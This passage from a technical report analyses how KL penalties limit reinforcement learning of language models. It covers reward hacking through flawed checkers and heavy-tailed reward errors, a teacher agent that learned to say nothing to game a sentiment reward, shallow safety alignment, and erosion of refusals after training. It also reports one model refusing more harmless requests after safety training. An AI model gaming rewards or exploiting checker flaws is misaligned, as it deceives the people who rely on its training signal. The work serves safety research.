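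$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{1 - A(a)/\beta}$$

Here $A(a)$ is the average advantage of answer $a$ under the final policy. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, they show that the better-rewarded answer ends up with probability at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$. At $\beta = 0.04$ this bound is 99.84%, and it holds for any nonzero probability under the reference policy. With the same $\beta$, an exact KL penalty on the plain reward would let an answer that started at one in $10^{15}$ reach only 0.007%.

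The result does not account for clipping and assumes groups large enough to contain the rare answer. With 16 responses per group, almost every group would lack that answer, and the model would learn nothing about it from those groups. Vojnovic and Yun also show that correcting the KL estimate and no longer dividing by the standard deviation restores the ordinary exponential. *DeepSeek-V3.2* made both changes, so its $\beta$ is easier to interpret than that of a standard GRPO run.

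### How errors enter the exponent

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a part that reflects whether people would accept the output and a spurious part. Both parts go into the exponent. If the spurious part carries a tenth of the weight and rewards a confident tone, the odds of a confident response over an equally acceptable, less confident one rise by a factor of 12 when $\beta$ is 0.04, and by a factor of about $10^{43}$ when it is 0.001. The paper gives an example where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

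Errors in a program that checks answers can have the same effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a noisy checker and finds that, without a KL penalty, there is a sharp transition to giving only wrong answers once the noise favours them overall. Any $\beta$ above zero prevents this, but the share of wrong answers can get arbitrarily close to 100% as $\beta$ shrinks.

Pass/fail rewards can also leave out something that matters, such as whether a passing response used a sound method or a shortcut. *ARMOR* argues that a standard KL penalty lets a model collapse onto shortcuts if the reference policy already used them. The added penalty is small. If a tenth of the reference policy's passing responses use the shortcut, keeping only those adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, that increases the penalty by 0.09.

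In theory, a weak penalty shouldn't cause this collapse by itself, because the ideal policy keeps passing responses in their original proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that real networks can't represent the ideal policy exactly, and that lowering $\beta$ then favours policies that concentrate on a few correct outputs. His toy example has five outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original spread among correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the probability. His figures imply that the first policy scores higher only if $\beta$ is above about 0.064.

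A stronger penalty would help in each of these cases, but the policy would also learn less from the parts of the reward that are right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", since it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

### When errors have heavy tails

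Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty gives no protection against some errors in the reward. They treat the reward $U$ as the sum of true utility $V$ and an error $X$, and ask how quickly the probability of very large values falls under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

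Their construction starts from a high threshold $t$. It raises the chance of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold alone. A fraction $c/t$ of responses are now worth more than $t$ each, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

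With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises. For $c=10$, the table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with a light one, where it is $e^{-t}$. These calculations are original, but Kwa and colleagues also illustrate their theorem with a distribution whose tail falls as $t^{-3}$.

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
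|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Every row gains at least about 10 in average reward. With the light tail, this gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the divergence can be arbitrarily small, and a larger $c$ would give a larger gain at an equally small divergence. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference in all but one response in 100,000. If true utility is light-tailed, its average can't rise much at such a low KL divergence, even though average reward does. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

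Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as $\beta$ falls. Independence is a strong condition, though, and they doubt that it holds in practice. Other researchers have found that true quality falls as reward models are optimised harder, which the theorem rules out when errors are independent and light-tailed.

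An error can cause trouble even if it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, utilities range from −1 to 1, and the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. Selecting only the highest rewards then selects middling responses whose rewards are too high by chance. The paper gives the limit of their average utility as 0, while I calculate 1, but in either case the average levels off as selection becomes stricter.

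That example replaces the KL penalty with a cut-off on the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors defeat a cut-off too, so the problem isn't peculiar to KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), however, shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more than KL does, prevents unlimited gains for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves its guarantees for KL penalties only when the noise is light-tailed and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

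### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts from Llama 2-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the researchers give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy. The tests measure the whole reward, so they don't show directly that the errors are light-tailed, but heavy-tailed errors would usually have shown up in the reward.

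Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for the high-scoring nonsense sequence that takes 13.35 nats to use in 1% of responses. The paper reports the resulting gain in average reward as 0.02571, but its own expression, $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, gives 0.019. The reported figure comes from adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them. Either gain is trivial for that much KL divergence, since a policy could use the same 13.35 nats to produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the reference policy's responses.

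At a $\beta$ of 0.04, the penalty for using the sequence in 1% of responses is 0.53, far more than the gain. The penalty equals the gain at a $\beta$ of about 0.0014. At 0.001, the nonsense would score higher after the penalty than the reference policy's average response.

Results from two small reward models don't establish whether other rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more likely where rewards depend on outcomes in the world, such as an agent's trading profits. Capping the reward would restore the guarantee against unlimited gains, but a trading agent would then have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

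The theorem doesn't apply directly to the 0/1 rewards of RLVR, because they are bounded. No policy could raise its average 0/1 reward by more than about 0.012 at the 0.0003 nats in the table's last row. But the exponential factor still applies. If a checker wrongly accepts a rare trick, the trick earns an extra reward of 1, which at a $\beta$ of 0.04 is enough to make a one-in-a-billion trick the model's usual behaviour.

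### What training is likely to find

Real training may never get near these optima, because it reinforces only what the model has already tried. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, makes this argument with the example of rescuing someone from a burning building. A model generally won't blow up the building to get the person out quickly, even if that would score well, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

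In $N$ responses from a policy close to the reference, a behaviour with probability $p$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour and a million responses, that is 0.1%. The optimal policy might show the behaviour 98.6% of the time, but the training run would almost certainly never sample it, and so could not reinforce it. Even if the behaviour appeared once and was rewarded, a single update would usually leave it rare.

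In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, his post about the theorem, Kwa wrote that an observer might find it impossible to distinguish the base model from a policy that exploits the error. A reader commented that training would have to sample the extreme rewards to learn from them, and that developers could catch such outliers. Kwa agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He remained concerned about future training methods that make models pursue reward in situations they never met in training, or that work in ways people can't observe.

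A behaviour that appears about once in $N$ responses can be made universal with a KL divergence of at most $\ln N$ nats, which is 13.8 nats for a million responses and 20.7 for a billion. For any behaviour that a run of a million responses is likely to find, the penalty is therefore at most about 0.55 at a $\beta$ of 0.04, and 0.014 at 0.001. Neither would prevent a behaviour that gains a reward of 1. The penalty becomes a tighter limit than sampling only when $\beta$ is above $1/\ln N$, or 0.072 for a million responses. At 0.1, for example, it would hold back a behaviour with a probability of one in 30,000, which the run would sample about 33 times.

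By this arithmetic, limited exploration probably does more than the penalty to keep extreme behaviour out of many current runs. But limited exploration doesn't protect against flaws that the model finds easily. If the reference policy exploits a flaw in the checker 1% of the time, the exploit will appear within a few hundred training responses. Raising the rate to 99% requires a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, which is a penalty of 0.18 in reward at a $\beta$ of 0.04. One reader suggested in a reply to the forum post that the KL term mostly keeps sentences natural, so a model can still write long, elegant paragraphs that conclude in favour of blatant cheating.

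Training can also reach rare behaviour in stages. Suppose a harmful strategy combines three steps, and the reference policy takes each with a probability of one in 1,000. The whole strategy then has a probability of one in a billion. A million responses would probably not include it, but about 1,000 of them would include the first step. If that step earns a higher reward, it becomes common, and about one in 1,000 of the responses that include it will also include the second. Each stage takes 6.9 nats, and the total of 20.7 is far more than $\ln N$ for the $N$ responses sampled in any one stage.

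Here the penalty can discourage a strategy that training could find, because it counts the total distance from a fixed reference. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, the penalty for all three steps would be 0.83, which would outweigh any smaller reward they earned together. Replacing the reference during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 training steps for R1, removes this protection, because each new stage is then penalized only for its own 6.9 nats.

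### A reference policy that imitates people

Everything so far depends on the reference policy giving bad behaviour a very low probability. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate human text, and Cohen and colleagues argue that imitators assign too much probability to things that people would never do. A small divergence from the imitator is then weak evidence of a small divergence from the people it imitates.

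In the simplest example, a trusted person never takes a certain action, but an imitator takes it 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

More human data would help very slowly. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, an ideal imitator can't rule out a change of policy after some simple event that has never happened before. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The divergence at which an agent becomes dangerous therefore hardly rises as the imitator learns. They conclude that ideal Bayesian imitation would be the wrong goal for a reference policy.

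They also ran an experiment with Mixtral's base model as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the same base model played the student, and the agent got more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. At first they used an ordinary per-token KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became "swamped and ignored", and when they made it strong enough to prevent that, the agent didn't learn. We would expect this from the abrupt change in the exponential formula. They then replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total KL divergence in each conversation.

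With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, more silence was the natural continuation and added little divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of transcript comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

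Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations while keeping the same limit on total KL divergence, which lowers the average per token. Empty replies did not become less frequent with a limit of 10 nats, and they became more frequent with a limit of 20. A longer conversation leaves more room for empty replies after the switch to silence. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

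A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the base model probably made silence more likely than it is among people. The agent found the strategy by ordinary sampling, so the need to explore didn't prevent it either. The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple, since silence is simple but scored well only because of this particular reward.

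One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the trusted person that is reasonably plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If one plausible model gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and an agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the person.

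No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator for a language model. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the approach would fail when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could limit what it achieves, and they aim for performance that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic. Another comment in the discussion was that if past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The reply was that rewards can extend further than imitation, because a person could reasonably reward a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led there.

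## KL divergence and safety behaviour measured in trained models

The KL divergence needed for a change of behaviour can be calculated from two probabilities, but it takes measurements of trained models to find out how much KL divergence training produces and whether any of it weakens a model's refusals.

### How much KL divergence reinforcement learning produces

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They compared GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier ability, while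 those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal of it.

The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one, so the KL divergence takes them in the opposite order from the usual penalty. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image classifier, which Shenfeld and colleagues could train to convergence many times. These percentages are the same whether KL is counted per token or per response, so they don't show how many nats a run moved from the starting model.

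The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters more for safety than for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first, so their divergence is an average over what the starting model would write and mainly reflects behaviour that training has removed. The penalty puts the trained model first. If a behaviour rises from one in a million responses to 1%, the divergence is 0.01 nats in Shenfeld and colleagues' order and 0.08 in the penalty's. If it rises to 99%, the figures are 4.6 and 13.6. In the classifier, the penalty's order predicted forgetting almost as well as theirs, explaining 93% of the variation. But none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the relation between divergence and forgetting may not hold for refusals.

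Shenfeld and colleagues also investigated why reinforcement learning moves a model less than fine-tuning does. They compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of learning from wrong answers and learning from the model's own text. The two methods that used the model's own responses reached the same accuracy as the others with much less KL divergence, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. In the classifier, fine-tuning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The source of the training text therefore explains much of the difference between the two kinds of training. They didn't study off-policy runs, which make many updates from each batch.

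"RL's Razor" proves that policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence among those that always succeed. The proof assumes that any mixture of two possible policies is also a possible policy (a convex set), which isn't true of neural networks in general. In the paper's experiment with a classifier, reinforcement learning probably didn't reach that closest policy, because fine-tuning on the labels with the lowest possible KL divergence caused less forgetting.

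Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. With a finer format, the models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. Meng and colleagues measured a different kind of sparsity, in how the model's predictions change. Most predictions can stay the same even when every weight changes slightly.

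The evidence for totals in nats is rougher. Huan and colleagues' figure of 0.084 on mathematics problems, if it is an average per token, comes to 84 nats over 1,000 tokens. The cross-sampling experiments suggest a similar order of magnitude. If each of the 38 effective swaps that reproduced SimpleRL's gain, and each of the 280 for DAPO, marks a position where training added half a nat, about enough to move an even choice to 95/5, the totals would be 19 and 140 nats. These two totals are this report's own illustration, not measurements, because the divergence at each of those positions could be much larger or smaller and the other positions also contribute.

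By comparison, raising compliance with a request from 0.1% to 99% takes at least 6.8 nats. A limit of 19 nats per response is almost three times that minimum, and a limit of 140 nats is about twenty times. A KL limit loose enough for training to achieve the reasoning gain in practice could therefore also allow many reversals of single decisions.

Such a limit would still have to be measured on the relevant prompts. The figure of 84 nats is for mathematics problems, and a model's divergence on harmful requests could be far smaller or larger.

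### Why refusals depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base models with safety-trained ("aligned") versions. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

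The base models, which had received no safety training, then continued from a refusal written for them. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

| Base model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" | Aligned version, no set opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

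Most of the effect of safety training came from a few opening words of refusal, because the base models had already learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on declining.

Qi and colleagues also measured token-level KL between the aligned and base models along a harmful answer to each instruction. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call "shallow safety alignment". This isn't the sequence-level KL, because another model wrote the answers and the aligned models would almost never have produced them. It shows what an aligned model would predict if a response had already begun to comply. After the first few tokens, those predictions were close to the base model's.

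That explains why the safeguard is fragile. If a response gets past its opening without a refusal, the model's later predictions do little to bring it back to refusing. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to refuse at once hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so reinforcement learning can't teach it to recover from one. A KL penalty similarly does little to constrain the model's predictions on text it rarely generates.

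Shallow alignment also resembles the policy that would produce refusals at the lowest KL divergence, because that policy makes no further changes once the opening has determined whether the response is a refusal. A penalty on total KL, or any training that tends towards small changes, would therefore favour a shallow safeguard over one that also covers unlikely continuations.

### An explanation from gradients

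Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the concentration by what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to carry on in the way the text has begun. In its formal version, there is some position $t_c$ after which the base model is nearly certain of every next token in a refusal:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

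The softmax formula implies that a nearly certain prediction produces almost no gradient. Lyu and colleagues prove that the matrix of derivatives of the token probabilities with respect to the logits has a squared size below $2\epsilon$ after $t_c$. They conclude from this that early training mostly changes the tokens that start a refusal. The argument covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

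Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in both kinds of response rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They regard probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing, and say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption.

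The theorem applies to models more predictable than the ones measured. The squared size it bounds can't exceed 0.25 for any distribution, so a limit of $2\epsilon$ is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.125, which means next-token probabilities above 87.5%. At a probability of 0.5, a token still has a considerable gradient. The average may, however, combine many near-certain tokens with some free choices of wording. Gradients at those choices would change the model's style of refusing but have little effect on whether it refuses. The account is still a plausible description of the direction of the effect.

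Consistency also makes a model less safe, because once it has begun to comply with a harmful request, it tends to continue. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that making refusals longer or deeper is not enough, and that training should teach a model to stop a harmful continuation wherever it starts.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same early peak by comparing two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, rather than a model before and after training. Only one copy was given an extra instruction about safety. They compared the two copies' predictions on responses that the copy without the instruction had written to 500 harmful prompts. Token-level KL, averaged over both directions, spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30.

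"Here", "Sure" and "Certainly" had unusually large divergences even after allowing for their position, as did formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. A bold title is not harmful in itself, but it probably signals that a full answer will follow. A hand-compiled list of suspicious words could easily omit it.

### Moving the decision to a later token

Safety-relevant divergence can occur after the start of the output. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. They trained it with GRPO on labelled multi-turn conversations. In the simpler of two versions, the model earned the reward if its decision matched the label and a reply followed.

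Token-level KL between the trained and untrained models, both given the same format instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. On five sets of harmful conversations, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with the format instructions alone, and to 90.4% after training. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. The Llama model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, with the refusal rate rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

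Other experiments support the idea that the decision controls the reply. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line from the format and trained with the same data and a judge's reward, safety fell on every test set. On conversations written by human testers, it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment did much less damage. Replies still became safer when the loss covered only the tokens up to and including the decision. Forcing the decision to be "refuse" produced a safe reply in every case, even before training.

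The decision word is therefore a pivotal token by design. Ma and colleagues argue that their format removes the single weak point of shallow alignment, but the format seems only to move that weak point, because the reply now depends heavily on one word. The advantage is that developers know where the word is and can monitor it.

Safety training may change a reasoning model's reasoning or only its answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on a benchmark that grades the reasoning and the answer separately.

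| Training | Safety of the answer | Safety reasoning in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| GRPO, one overall safety reward | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| SAVeR², four separate rewards | 98.9 | 77.9 |

Training with a single reward for safe responses made the answers almost entirely safe but barely changed the reasoning score. The higher reasoning score in the last row is partly expected, since one of the four rewards is for explicit safety reasoning. But the middle row suggests that a model can reason at length while its safety comes from a change elsewhere, perhaps in the few tokens where it begins its answer. Comparing the token distributions before and after training would show where the change occurred.

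### Refusals before and after training on mathematics and code

These experiments rewarded safety, whereas most RLVR rewards correct mathematics or working code, and any effect on refusals is accidental. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured that effect by comparing Qwen2.5 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison used 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, including 1,000 from BeaverTails. One automatic grader classified each response as harmful or not, and another scored it from 0 to 4.

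Cho and colleagues report that the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 4.1. The share rose by 24.8 points in two models that other teams had trained with supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety.

Their results for individual models are less reassuring. The last column of the table is an original calculation that pools all five collections. The average of its first six rows matches the published fall of 3.2 points.

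| Starting model | Training | Harmful on BeaverTails, before | After | Change over all prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code (GRPO) | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
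| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

All of the average improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model that had little safety to lose because it gave harmful responses to most of the BeaverTails prompts before training. The other four RLVR models all became more harmful, by an average of 2.4 points, which is about three times the standard error if the responses are treated as independent. The average rise was 2.3 points among the three that started from instruction-tuned models, which are the ones with safeguards to preserve.

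Cho and colleagues tested only whether the pooled change was an increase, which can't reveal a rise in some models if a larger fall in others outweighs it. The second grader's scores were mixed. On BeaverTails, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 1.09 to 1.35, but the code-trained model's fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

RLVR still did far less harm than fine-tuning. At 32 billion parameters, with the same starting model, harmful responses rose by 4 points after RLVR and by 15 and 34 points after fine-tuning. Overall, short RLVR runs on mathematics or code made models that refused harmful requests slightly less likely to do so. These runs used early stopping and fairly easy problems, so they are weak evidence about runs of thousands of steps. The prompts were all single requests for text, so the tests didn't cover what an agent might do with tools.

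Cho and colleagues attribute RLVR's advantage to its verifiable reward. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training text's source, because the fine-tuned models learned from reasoning that other models had written. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest that the advantage comes from the source of the text. Fu and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Their model learned safety from its own responses, with token-by-token guidance from a safety-prompted copy of itself and no verifiable reward. This method balanced safety and reasoning better than fine-tuning on fixed responses that the model had written earlier, and the gains were largest in the smallest models.

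### What the theoretical bounds leave out

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. They consider the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which reweights each possible path through a response by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the path's chance of success. If $s$ is the chance that a path is safe and $w=e^{g/\beta}$, the change in safety is at most

$$\frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,\,w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

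If safety and success are independent under the reference policy, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Otherwise, Cho and colleagues prove that the change is no greater than $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ also measures the distance between two distributions, but gives much more weight to large increases in probability than KL does.

Safety is a probability, so it can't change by more than 1, and the second bound is informative only if $\chi^2$ is below 1. For a policy that raises its success rate from $p$ to $q$ by the cheapest route,

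$$\chi^2 = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% gives 0.64, which allows safety to change by up to 80 percentage points. Raising it from 8.2% to 44.8%, as DAPO did on AIME 2024, gives 1.8, and the bound allows any change. These examples are this report's own calculations and treat each success rate as if it applied to a single prompt.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory treats each prompt separately. Mathematics training doesn't reward responses to harmful requests, so the ideal policy would respond to them exactly as before. The trained models responded differently, because updates meant to improve a model's algebra can also change its refusals.

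A calculation by Sun and colleagues describes this side effect. They wanted to know how much a safety update damages reasoning, and found that to first order the damage is proportional to the overlap between two gradients. The same overlap determines how much a reasoning update of size $\eta$ damages safety:

$$\text{loss of safety} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s,\,g_r\rangle$$

where $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If they point in similar directions, a step that improves reasoning also improves safety. If they conflict, safety declines. Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient to protect reasoning. When they left this step out, their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 was 90.6% instead of 93.1%. The correction didn't protect everything, since the model's score on a programming benchmark still fell from 39.8% before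 safety training to 33.7% after it.

### The least KL divergence that these changes require

For each change, the measured rates of harmful responses give a lower limit on the average KL divergence per response over the prompts tested. These limits are original calculations using the formula for a yes-or-no behaviour.

| Change | Harmful before | Harmful after | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
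| Safety training, Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Safety training, Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 2.1% | 1.8 |
| Complete reversal of Gemma's safety training | 2.1% | 85.4% | 2.9 |
| GRPO for safety, Llama-3.1-8B with Ma and colleagues' format | 33.7% | 9.6% | 0.16 |
| RLVR on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 0.016 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% | 0.52 |

Reversing all the effects of safety training on Gemma's responses to these prompts takes a KL divergence of at least 2.9 nats per response. The erosion in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model takes only 0.016 nats, or about 0.00005 nats per token over a 300-token response. The real divergences were certainly larger, since training also changes wording, but a developer watching only the total could not tell how much of it came from fewer refusals.

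If Huan and colleagues' figure of 0.019 on ordinary instructions is an average per token, and training on mathematics affects responses to harmful requests equally, then a 325-token refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues would have a total KL divergence of 6.2 nats. That is more than twice the minimum for undoing Gemma's safety training. Drift of that size evidently doesn't usually undo safety training, because Cho and colleagues found only small changes after similar training. Most of the drift is presumably in phrasing.

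The total KL divergence on harmful prompts would be reassuring only if it were very small. With a limit of 1 nat per response, a model's rate of harmful responses could still rise from 10% to about 69%. Measuring that rate directly is easier and more informative than inferring it from KL.

### From single refusals to harmful actions

These studies measure how models reply to harmful requests. An agent can also do harm in the middle of a legitimate task, for example by going beyond what its user has authorised. The decision whether to do so may come thousands of tokens into a trace, after many tool calls, and no standard opening phrase marks it.

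Resampling is the natural way to look for it. One could directly apply Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method for mathematics, measuring the rate of the harmful action instead of the final answer.

This takes many samples when the action is rare. If an agent takes a harmful action 1% of the time, 100 continuations will contain no example of it in 37% of cases. To detect a doubling from 1% to 2% by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 2,300 continuations from just before the sentence and another 2,300 from just after it. Each continuation of an agent's trace also needs its own copy of the files, accounts or websites that the agent was using. The researcher would also have to force alternatives to any near-certain choice. Qi and colleagues forced tokens by setting the opening of a reply, and Ma and colleagues did so by overwriting decisions, but both studied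 replies in conversation.

Resampling locates where a decision was made, but it doesn't show whether training caused it. Testing that would require a cross-sampling experiment on harmful traces, using the model before and after training.

None of the experiments described here compares a model token by token before and after a training run that made it misaligned. *Sparse but Critical* swaps tokens between models before and after RLVR, but only on mathematics. Cho and colleagues measure harmful responses before and after RLVR, but don't compare the models token by token. Qi and colleagues compare models on harmful text, but study what safety training adds rather than how it is lost. It is therefore an inference from separate findings that changes at a few forks can make a reasoning model unsafe. The inference is reasonable for refusals, where a few words demonstrably control the reply, but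 much weaker for agents, whose harmful actions may build up over many small choices.

A first test could compare Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL version, since the weights of both are openly available. Harmful responses were 2.6 points more common after the SimpleRL training. The comparison could show whether the extra compliance begins at the opening words or later, though a rise this small would take thousands of responses to analyse.

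## Trials of KL penalties that differ by position

A standard KL penalty charges the same price per nat at every position. Several teams have tried a price $\beta_t$ that depends on the position:

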